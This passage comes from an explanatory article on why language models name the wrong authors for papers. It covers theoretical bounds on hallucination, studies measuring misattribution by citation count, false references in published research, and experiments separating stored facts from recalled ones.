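Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the Is-It-Valid bound. For arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability,

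$$\text{err}\ge \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of questions that the model answers falsely, when the questions come from the same source as those in the training text.
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the text answers exactly once divided by $N$. "I don't know" does not count as an answer.
- $\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong options for any question $c$. The 2 above it is there because each question has two acceptable replies, the right answer and "I don't know".
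- $N$ is the number of training examples. The term containing it allows for chance in which facts the text happens to include.
- $\delta$ is the miscalibration, as before.

Suppose that $N$ is 100 million, 20% of the examples are singletons, each birthday has 364 wrong options and the model is perfectly calibrated. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is $(35+110.5)/10{,}000$, or 0.0146. The error rate is therefore at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, which is about 0.18. The next table changes one number at a time.

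| Case | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| The example above | at least 18.0% |
| 10 billion examples | at least 19.3% |
| 1 million examples | at least 7.7% |
| $\delta=0.1$ | at least 8.0% |
| 10 wrong options per question | no guarantee |

The bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate in the first case would be at most 20.1%.

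The original bound by Kalai and Vempala was harder to apply to birthdays because, at the same 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound would guarantee nothing at a singleton rate of 20%.

### Which questions the errors fall on

The theorem uses singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, only to estimate how many other facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one expects base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This wording encourages the reading that models get the singletons wrong, but the facts a model hallucinates on need not be the ones that appear once.

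To prove a lower limit on mistakes in the Is-It-Valid test, Kalai and colleagues count only questions that the training text never answers. They remark that a model could classify the answered questions perfectly by memorising their answers. Training cannot depend on the right answers to the unanswered questions, so one can imagine drawing those answers at random after training. On average, the model does no better on these questions than a coin toss.

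The calibrated model used to show that the bound is nearly tight memorises every answer in the text, including those that appear only once. For all other questions, it guesses evenly among the options. If 20 million answers appeared only once, it would get all 20 million right. Its errors would all come from the roughly 20% of future questions that the text does not answer.

In the terms used earlier, these errors are unsupported, not divergent, because $A(q)$ is empty. The theorem proves that a calibrated model must invent some answers that are not in its training text, but not that it must contradict a fact that appears there even once.

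*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) takes the other view and describes singletons, which it calls monofacts, as the facts "most vulnerable to hallucination". That may be true of real models, since they can easily fail to retain a fact mentioned only once. But this is a claim about how well models learn, and it needs separate evidence.

Kalai and Vempala thought that their theorem did not explain invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a paper is likely to appear several times in a large collection of text. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. Few papers other than very recent ones would be missing from the text, so calibration would not require a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited model capacity as a possible cause.

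### What would make a model contradict its text

Kalai and colleagues have a separate account of errors about things that the text does contain, which they call the "poor model" case. A model may be of a kind that cannot represent the right answers, or training may have settled on a poor version of it. If even the best classifier that this kind of model can provide gets a share $\text{opt}$ of the Is-It-Valid test wrong, and each question has one right answer among $C$ choices, then

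$$\text{err}\ge 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}$$

This version does not depend on calibration. The example is a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two words before it. The model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart. Here $C$ is 2 and $\text{opt}$ is 1/2, so the model is wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in its training text.

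The same thing would happen with authors. "*Pride and Prejudice* was written by" and "*Great Expectations* was written by" end in the same two words, so a trigram model would give Austen the same probability after both. The model would therefore contradict its training text, which has the right answer.

Modern models can use the whole title, so they don't have this defect. A limit on memory could have a similar effect. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculated how large it would be. They consider $Q$ questions with $K$ possible answers each, and assign the right answers at random. The training text answers $M$ of the questions, and the model can store $B$ bits about them. Its error rate is then at least

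$$\frac MQ\,d\!\left(\frac BM\right)+\left(1-\frac MQ\right)\left(1-\frac1K\right)$$

The second part is the cost of guessing when the text has no answer. The first part is the cost of storing facts imperfectly. The function $d(r)$ is the lowest error rate that anyone can achieve with $r$ bits per fact. It is zero once $r$ reaches $\log_2 K$, and below that it is the solution of

$$\log_2K+d\log_2d+(1-d)\log_2(1-d)-d\log_2(K-1)=r$$

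Storing a fact with ten possible answers takes 3.32 bits. Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum error rates for 5,000 questions and a memory of 160 bits.

| Facts in the text | Bits per fact | Error on facts in the text | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the training text grows, the model does slightly better overall but much worse on the facts in that text. These errors do contradict the text. The singleton theorem leaves them out because it puts no limit on the model's memory.

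Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models. They paired random character strings with random digits and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on sentences stating the pairs. They trained only a small set of added parameters and varied its size. When there were few facts, the model recalled them well at every size tested. As the number of facts grew, versions with fewer added parameters failed first, and error rates approached the 90% expected from guessing. A 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek failed sooner on paraphrased questions than on direct ones. The error rate for strings that had never appeared in training stayed near 90% throughout.

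This is good evidence that a model can lose facts it was trained on when too many are stored in the same parameters. It is weaker evidence about why a model names the wrong author, because the added parameters are only a rough stand-in for memory and the facts had no pattern. The earlier estimates of capacity also suggest that a shortage of space is not the whole explanation.

Other recent work connects errors to limited memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) presents a theorem about deciding whether a statement belongs to a set of facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) treats the calibration and compression accounts as complementary. This seems right, since they explain errors on different questions.

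### Experiments on singletons and calibration

Miao and Kearns tested how singletons, calibration and false statements are related. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example was a film record with six items in a fixed order: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Every model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own. Miao and Kearns drew the training samples so that some had many repeats and others almost none.

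As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. This fits the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model's error rate to fall below the singleton rate. These models became more miscalibrated as the singleton rate rose.

However, the experiment mixes errors caused by missing facts with errors caused by a poor model. A bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can give a science-fiction film the year of another science-fiction film, even if the right year is in its training data. Many of the false records may have contradicted the text, and the experiment does not separate them from invented ones.

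Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples twice. With 5,000 training records, repeating 312 of them halved the rate of false records in some cases. Repeating all the records eliminated the effect because it restored the original proportions.

They then fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer singletons again meant fewer false statements. In one test, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%.

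That figure comes from T5-small, a model with a separate component for reading its input. Most of today's assistants are built more like GPT-2, and in two versions of GPT-2 the same late repetition increased false statements. Repetition early in training reduced them by 8–10%.

The 40% also refers to biographies that the model wrote freely. Miao and Kearns separately asked the models to complete prompts such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". Repetition hardly changed the models' accuracy on these prompts, while a normally trained model's accuracy kept improving slowly. A model that writes freely can avoid errors by writing about people it knows well, but not when a user asks about a particular paper.

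### Models that only recite or abstain

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting passages from an error-free text. Neither kind of model contradicts the theorem, because neither is calibrated. The first never produces the facts in the text, and the second gives no probability to true statements that the text doesn't contain.

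In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model cannot escape the problem just by giving up calibration, as Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training text. Almost all of these new statements will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated, so only a model that never goes beyond its text is safe. For example, if at most a million statements are true and a billion are absent from the text, then with at least 95% probability, at least 98% of the innovation rate comes from false statements.

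The result depends on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that combines two documents to work out who used a pen name, for example, is innovating, but it has good reason for its answer. Das and Srivastava also tested simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But their judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether each text could be a review, which tests whether it makes sense rather than whether it is true.

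### Facts that a model can partly guess

Real facts are less arbitrary than the theorem requires. A paper's title reveals its field, and often its period, which narrows the list of likely authors. If only ten wrong authors are plausible, the term $2/\min_c|E_c|$ is 0.2, and a singleton rate of 20% does not imply any minimum error rate above zero.

The model still makes errors. If 20% of questions have no answer in the text and the model guesses evenly among 11 names, it will be wrong on about 18% of all questions. The bound is too loose to show this when there are few options.

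Patterns in who writes what make some answers more likely than others, which lowers the error rate on missing facts but still leaves many errors. Suppose that one researcher wrote half of the missing papers in a field, a second wrote 30% and a third 20%. A calibrated model that samples names in these proportions is right 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%, of the time. A model that always named the first researcher would be right 50% of the time.

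Another difficulty is that Good and Turing's method assumes each example is an independent draw, but developers remove duplicate documents before training. If they removed every repeated mention of a fact, all the facts would be singletons, and the method would wrongly estimate that almost everything was missing. So the singleton count in a deduplicated training text does not directly give a model's minimum error rate.

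### Assistants after post-training

The theorem concerns base models, but people mostly use assistants. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 found that post-training made it less calibrated, so $\delta$ may be large for an assistant, and the theorem may no longer guarantee errors. Kalai and Vempala expected this, and suggested that post-training reduces false statements but makes models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still guess because common tests give no credit for "I don't know". This explanation is separate from the singleton theorem.

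### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly that any model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and that of a function that is correct for every input. They reach this conclusion by using results from learning theory to show that no computable model can learn every computable function.

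A standard way to prove such results is a diagonal argument, which starts with a list of all the models and a list of all the questions. The next step is to define a function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list then gives a different answer from this function to at least one question.

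An argument of this kind doesn't show how often a model is wrong, or whether it is wrong about anything people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes inevitability from frequency in its title. Kalai and Vempala likewise note that any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally hallucinate, so the rate is what matters. They warn against concluding from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable.

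Kalai and colleagues respond to the claim that hallucination is inevitable with the question-and-answer program described earlier, which never hallucinates by their definition. By Xu and colleagues' definition, the program hallucinates whenever it outputs "I don't know" for a question that has an answer. Both results can be true because Xu and colleagues require a correct answer to every question, while Kalai and colleagues require only that the program avoid false answers.

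Kalai and colleagues accept that some answers are too hard to compute. Their example is a model that must decode a message without the key to a secure cipher. If a calibrated model cannot break the cipher but has to answer like the solved examples in its training text, it will nearly always be wrong. But "I don't know" is a valid reply here too, and a model that gives up calibration can give it every time.

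## How often models name the wrong authors

Theorems can give a minimum error rate for an idealised model, but only tests on real papers can show how often assistants name the wrong authors. The results vary widely, partly because misattribution takes several forms and each study counts only some of them.

### Forms of misattribution

In the simplest case, a model gives a real title and the wrong authors. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to recommend papers on computer science topics. One recommendation was "Self-Supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive", a real paper by Xiao Liu and six colleagues, but GPT-4.1 credited it to five other people.

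A model can also credit the right person with the wrong work. *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI by the media executive Steven Rosenbaum, appeared in May 2026. It quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, and cites her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she actually said the words in a 2023 radio interview. The New York Times found the mistake, and the Miami Herald also ran the Times report, under the title *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, but Broussard said the mistake could be either an AI hallucination or an ordinary misattribution. Nature (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reference credited a researcher named Cabanac with an article in *Nature*. The article's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published.

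Some references combine parts of several real ones. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One answer was a paper that does not exist, but most of its parts resemble something real.

| Part | GPT-4.1's reference | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, two of the three authors of a 2007 marketing paper |
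| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal of that name |

The surnames are real, but the initials are wrong. The overlap suggests the model combined several records, although it doesn't prove that these papers were the source.

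Rosenbaum's book also contains invented quotations. In one, the technology journalist Kara Swisher compares an AI model to a mirror, but she told the Times she never said this. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 faulty quotations, which remained after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He says the editing caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read well.

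A model that names the wrong author for a real paper can contradict its training text, while any authors it names for an invented paper are only unsupported by that text. Rosenbaum's quotations are harder to classify because he also used the assistants to summarise documents and refine language. If a model altered a quotation in a document he had supplied, it contradicted the prompt, whatever its training text contained.

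### A test on 9,108 papers

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models name the wrong authors for real papers. The researchers drew 10 million records at random from a 2019 database of academic publications, then removed books, patents, non-English papers and records with doubtful author names, which left 1.92 million papers. Half of these had seven citations or fewer, so a random sample would have included almost no famous papers. The researchers therefore sorted the papers into 13 citation ranges and drew up to 100 per range in each of eight fields (medicine, biology, chemistry, computer science, psychology, physics, materials science and mathematics), for a total of 9,108 papers.

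The researchers gave the title and year of each paper to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked who wrote it. The models could not search the web. The prompt contained six solved examples and an instruction to return only a list of names. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results do not cover the newest assistants.

Papers in the sample had 3.7 authors on average, and many answers were partly right. To score them, the researchers counted the names that the model got right ($M$), the wrong names it added ($H$) and the real authors it left out ($U$). The error rate for one paper is

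$$\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}$$

The next table applies this to the invented paper by Baker, Novak and Hill.

| Model's answer | Right | Wrong | Left out | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, Novak, Hill | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Baker, Novak | 2 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Baker, Martin, Chen | 1 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Martin, Chen | 0 | 2 | 3 | 100% |

The names can be in any order, and a name counts as correct if the surname and first initial match. An average error rate of 36% means that at most 64% of the lists were completely correct, and fewer if any answers earned partial credit.

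### Citation counts and the training text

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether models do better on papers that appear more often in their training text. Kandpal and colleagues had found in 2023 that models answered quiz questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents were relevant to the question. Since the training text of the three models is secret, Zhong and colleagues used citation counts as a stand-in for how often each paper appears in it.

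To check the stand-in, they took 6,048 papers and searched two open collections of training text for each title together with its first author's name. One collection, with 6.1 trillion tokens, belongs to the open model OLMo 2. The other, RedPajama, is a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training text with 1.4 trillion tokens. In the OLMo text, the average number of matches rose from 0.02 for papers with at most two citations to 661 for papers with more than 4,096. In RedPajama, it rose from 0.02 to 85.

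Despite these averages, at least half of the papers in every citation range except the highest had no match in either collection. The search also depended on exact capitalisation. When the researchers capitalised every word of the titles, the average for the most-cited papers in the OLMo text fell from 661 to 18. Citation counts are therefore a reasonable guide to how often large groups of papers appear in training text, but a poor one for any single paper.

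Kalai and Vempala expected nearly every paper to appear several times in a large collection of text. The search can't show whether they were right, because a paper without a match may still appear in another format. Some wrong answers about rarely cited papers probably contradict the training text and others are merely unsupported by it, but nobody knows the proportions.

### Error rates by number of citations

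For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows a closely related figure, the share of names given that were wrong, averaged over the three models.

| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Names that were wrong |
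|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95.4% |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 93.2% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 85.5% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% |
| 2,049–4,096 | 0.03% | 48.2% |
| 4,097 or more | 0.01% | 23.9% |

Most of the improvement comes at citation counts that few papers reach. On average, about 95% of the names models give for a paper picked at random are wrong, when all 13 ranges are weighted by the number of papers in them. People mostly ask about better-known papers, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

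Zhong and colleagues also found that each doubling of citations reduced the odds of error by 34–36%, holding constant the field, year, title length and number of authors. Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, so an error rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Reducing those odds by 36% gives 5.8 to 1, or an error rate of 85%.

GPT-4o's error rate also varied by field, averaging 97% in materials science, 87% in computer science and 85% in physics. Longer author lists do not explain the differences, since papers in medicine had more authors than those in materials science but a lower error rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many materials science papers are behind paywalls or in PDF files that are hard to convert, while computer scientists post their work openly and discuss it online. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

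### The effect of forcing an answer

Zhong and colleagues asked the models for names without giving them the option to reply "I don't know". A model that had learned nothing about a paper could only guess, so the figures may overstate how often an assistant would volunteer a wrong author. The researchers leave measuring the effect of an "unknown" option to future work. GPT-4o could decline to answer in the *HalluLens* test but rarely did, which suggests that the option alone might not change its results much. However, those questions came from Wikipedia, and a model might decline more often when asked about a paper that nobody cites.

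The wording of the prompt had little effect. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 1,004 papers with three prompts, including one that stressed care and one that described the model as a seasoned expert. Its average error rate stayed between 86% and 87%. They set the temperature to zero here, so random sampling cannot explain the errors.

### Later authors and short lists

When a model got at least one author right, it was more likely to miss authors further down the list. GPT-4o missed the first author in 42% of these cases and the tenth in 71%. Senior researchers often come last in an author list, but the models were no better at naming them.

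Names later in a model's answer were also less reliable. The first author GPT-4o listed was wrong 34% of the time, and the tenth was wrong 76% of the time. The figures were 21% and 57% for DeepSeek-R1, and 24% and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snowballing would produce this pattern, because one wrong name makes others more likely. The training text could also produce it, because many reference lists give the first few authors and replace the rest with "et al." The test does not separate the two explanations.

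Models also added names to short author lists. They gave an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, 2.3 of them wrong, and 10.0 names for papers with 11 or more authors, 7.0 of them wrong. For single-author papers, the average was 3.1 names in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 in mathematics. The models seem to have learned how many authors papers in each field usually have, and to have used that number when they had not learned the actual one.

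The wrong names also reflected who publishes research. By a rough classification of surnames, Chinese names made up 16.2% of author names in the full dataset and 17.3% of the wrong names. A model that guessed each kind of name about as often as it appears in the dataset would produce similar shares.

### Picking the right authors from four lists

Zhong and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on the same papers with multiple-choice questions. Each question had four author lists of equal length. One was correct, and the other three used names drawn at random from papers in the same field. GPT-4o picked the right list for 84% of the papers with at most two citations, although it could name almost none of their authors unaided.

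Guessing would score 25%, so the researchers rescaled the scores so that guessing would score zero. If $a$ is the share of right answers, the rescaled score is $(a-0.25)/0.75$, which turns 84% into 79%.

Random names make the test easy, so the researchers repeated it in two harder versions. In the first, they made each wrong list by replacing one name in the correct list with someone else from the field. In the second, they kept the first author and replaced one of the others with a real collaborator of the first author. For papers with one author, the wrong options were three of that author's collaborators. The table compares the rescaled scores with GPT-4o's accuracy (100% minus its error rate) when it had to name the authors itself.

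| Citations | Naming the authors | Random lists | One name replaced | One collaborator replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 33–64 | 3.8% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 74.3% |
| 513–1,024 | 18.2% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 81.8% |
| 4,097 or more | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

When asked to name the authors, GPT-4o had an error rate above 50% on 8,342 of the papers. It could still pick out the right list for 94% of these papers when the alternatives were random, and for 77% when the alternatives used collaborators. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the failures come from difficulty retrieving knowledge rather than a lack of it.

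The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because GPT-4o could have picked many of the right lists without knowing who wrote the paper. A model that associates Novak with heart surgery can match that name to a title about heart valves. Members of a real team also tend to share a speciality, and often a country, unlike people whose names are drawn at random from all of medicine. The fall from 79% to 53% when the alternatives were collaborators suggests that such clues helped with the least-cited papers.

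The harder versions introduce another clue. Suppose the correct answer is Baker, Novak and Hill, and the four options are:

- Baker, Novak, Hill
- Baker, Chen, Hill
- Baker, Novak, Price
- Baker, Stone, Hill

Novak appears twice and Hill three times, while Chen, Price and Stone appear once each. Someone who has not seen the paper's title can still find the right answer by choosing the list with the most repeated names. This method fails in the collaborator version for papers with one or two authors, because only one name differs between the options and each alternative appears once. Scoring those papers separately would show whether GPT-4o benefited from the method.

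The search of open training text found almost no mentions of papers with at most two citations, yet GPT-4o recognised who wrote most of them. Either the search missed many mentions, or GPT-4o's training text contained far more of these papers, or the model relied on what it had learned about the researchers from their other work. The multiple-choice test is good evidence that GPT-4o has learned something about these researchers, but weaker evidence that it stored who wrote each paper.

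### Signs of familiarity before the answer begins

For each token of a prompt, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Companies do not reveal the hidden states of their commercial models, so Zhong and colleagues studied two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had produced any names, and fitted a formula that predicted the paper's citation count from that hidden state.

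The formula accounted for 62% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. A formula using only the title's words accounted for 13%, and one using the field, year, title length and number of authors accounted for 4%. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among the papers, the predictions became useless, as expected if the method works. So the models' hidden states contain information about how well known a paper is, beyond what is in its title.

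Qwen's error rate fell from 99.4% for the tenth of papers with the lowest predicted citations to 84.3% for the tenth with the highest. About 97% of all the names the two models gave were wrong.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered each model's hidden states while it answered questions about 50 papers that it normally handled well. They calculated the average difference between the states for papers the model got right and papers it got wrong, and subtracted a multiple of that difference from the hidden states. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% for Qwen and from 36% to 82% for Mistral. Random changes of the same size raised it less, to between 30% and 48% for Qwen and to about 50% for Mistral.

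Shifting the states the other way did not help the models name authors they had failed to name. The information therefore seems to work like a sense of familiarity with a paper, which the researchers could disrupt but not turn into the missing names. They do not claim that it is the mechanism behind the errors.

### When the model chooses the papers

Niimi's test gave much better results for famous papers. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, and Niimi checked the 100 references by hand on Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely right, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

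For the references that matched a real paper, Niimi used a program to score each one's textual similarity to the correct version, with 1 meaning practically identical. The scores rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. According to Niimi, the model begins to shift from inventing details to recalling them at about 90 citations, and reproduces references almost word for word above about 1,200. An earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), puts these thresholds at about 100 and 1,000.

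The lower threshold is the midpoint of a curve fitted to the similarity scores, which were rescaled so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest 1. It does not mark the point at which half of the references are right. The upper threshold, 1,248 citations, is the count for the least-cited paper in the group of nearly perfect references. Some papers with more citations were still given wrong authors. The self-supervised learning paper with five wrong authors had 2,613 citations, and GPT-4.1 also gave mostly wrong authors for a paper with 3,143. The similarity score is a poor guide to whether the authors are right, since the reference with five wrong authors still scored 0.829.

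Niimi also examined which details GPT-4.1 got right in the 68 partly correct references. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. This order makes sense because web pages often mention a paper by its title and first author, while volume and page numbers seldom appear outside reference lists. But titles came first partly because references were classed as partly correct mainly when their titles matched real papers.

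The accuracy of the year showed no relation to citations. The earlier version had described the year as a detail that GPT-4.1 tended to get right. Niimi's later explanation is that the model guesses a year from the period when a topic was most active. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 filled in as the year. Niimi prints five faulty references to real papers in full. GPT-4.1 dated four of them 2023, although the papers are from 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. It gave the correct year, 2022, for the fifth. It may have copied 2023 from the template or chosen a year that sounded recent.

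### Why the two studies disagree

In Zhong and colleagues' test, 58% of the author names were wrong for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations. Niimi reports nearly perfect references for papers with about that many citations or more. The results probably differ mainly because GPT-4.1 chose which papers to recommend in Niimi's test, while Zhong and colleagues chose the papers in theirs.

Suppose a field has 100 papers with about 1,500 citations each, and a model can correctly identify who wrote 30 of them. If researchers ask about all 100, the model fails on 70. If they ask it to recommend five papers, it can name five of the 30 and make no mistakes. A recommendation is likely to start with a high-probability title, which often belongs to a paper the model has learned well. The median citation count was 818 for the references in Niimi's sample and seven for the papers that Zhong and colleagues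 drew from.

Other differences probably widened the gap. All of Niimi's topics were in computer science, one of the easier fields in the larger test. GPT-4.1 could also shorten a long author list. Its nearly perfect reference for the GPT-3 paper gives six names, an ellipsis and the last author, and Zhong and colleagues would have counted every missing name as an error.

A model may therefore give many correct names when asked for well-known papers on a popular topic, but it will usually give wrong ones when asked who wrote a particular obscure paper.

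### Newer models

Assistants have become less likely to invent whole references. Niimi cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 entirely made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%. Niimi also mentions a test of 1,000 references in which two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, still made up papers.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a check of 69,557 references from ten commercial models. No model gave formal references unless prompted to. The invented references had 1.81 authors on average, fewer than the real ones. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with models padding the author lists. The difference may be because a model that invents a paper has no real title from which to infer a large team. When three or more models agreed on a reference, its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models rarely agree when they are guessing, as the three different titles for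 Kalai's dissertation show.

### False references in published papers

Authors sometimes copy such references into their own work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They looked up each title in two large databases and found 95.1%. For the rest, they used a language model to remove non-academic items and repair badly extracted titles, then searched Google Scholar.

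Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because they contained formatting errors or cited publications that the databases don't cover. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models were widely used. This avoids attributing ordinary mistakes to AI, but it can't identify which references a model invented.

| Archive | Estimated share of references that were false, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
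|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 false references in 2025. Fields where authors used language models more had more false references, which supports the view that AI caused most of the rise. The false references were spread thinly over many papers. A separate count described by Fortune (2026) shows the same pattern, with only one or two invented references in the vast majority of affected papers. Authors seem to accept a few of a model's suggestions without checking them.

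These shares are far below the error rates in laboratory tests. Zhao and colleagues note that in experiments from 2023 to 2025, between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-generated references were false. Most references in published papers do not come from a model, and authors catch some of the false ones. The method also counts only titles that do not exist. A real title with the wrong authors passes as a match, so the study does not estimate the error that Zhong and colleagues measured.

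In references to papers that do not exist, the authors' names were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher with a publication record. When a name did match someone, that person had on average 69% more publications than the authors in comparable real references.

Journals remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85% of the false references remained. Future models may train on those articles. If one repeats a false reference, its answer will agree with its training text, and the error will be an imitative falsehood instead of an invention.

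## Facts that are stored but not recalled

GPT-4o could often pick a paper's authors from a list even when it could not name them without one. So a model that gives a wrong name may still have the right one stored in its parameters in some form.

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it can reproduce the fact from the context in which it learned it, such as the opening of the sentence that states it.
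- *Recall* means producing the fact in answer to a question, without seeing the answer.
- *Recognition* means picking the right answer from a list that also contains wrong ones.

Suppose a review article in the training text says that surgeons first tested a certain heart valve in 2011, in a trial by Baker. When asked who ran the trial, Model A and Model B both answer "Martin". A researcher then gives each model the review article up to the words "in a trial by". Model A writes "Martin" again, but Model B writes "Baker". Model A lacks the fact, while Model B has encoded it but failed to recall it when first asked. The researcher could not have distinguished the two models from their first answers. The difference matters because more training text might help Model A learn the fact, but Model B has already stored it.

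### Reciting a biography without answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately produced failures of recall in a 2023 experiment. As in their study of storage capacity, they trained small models from scratch on invented biographies with six details each. Every biography gave the details in the same order, starting with the birth date and ending with the employer and city of work. The biographies covered 100,000 people and were the models' only training text at this stage. One model, with 124 million parameters, went through the set 540 times.

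The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The models learned to answer the practice questions almost perfectly. They had also processed the biographies of the people in the test hundreds of times and could recite them, predicting the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did better on birth dates, which came straight after the name in every biography, but still got only 33% right. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the text.

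These errors are certain divergences, because the researchers wrote the whole training text.

Varying the biographies almost eliminated the problem.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, in shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in shuffled orders | 96.6% |

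To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fitted simple formulas to predict each detail from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When every person had one biography, the formula for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached almost 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding details together, not from the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so the model does not recall the employer. When the biographies varied, the formulas could predict all six details as soon as the name had appeared.

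If a paper appears in the training data only as the fourteenth item in a reference list that many websites copied, a model might learn the paper's authors as the names that follow the thirteenth item. It could then recite the list but fail to name the authors when given only the paper's title.

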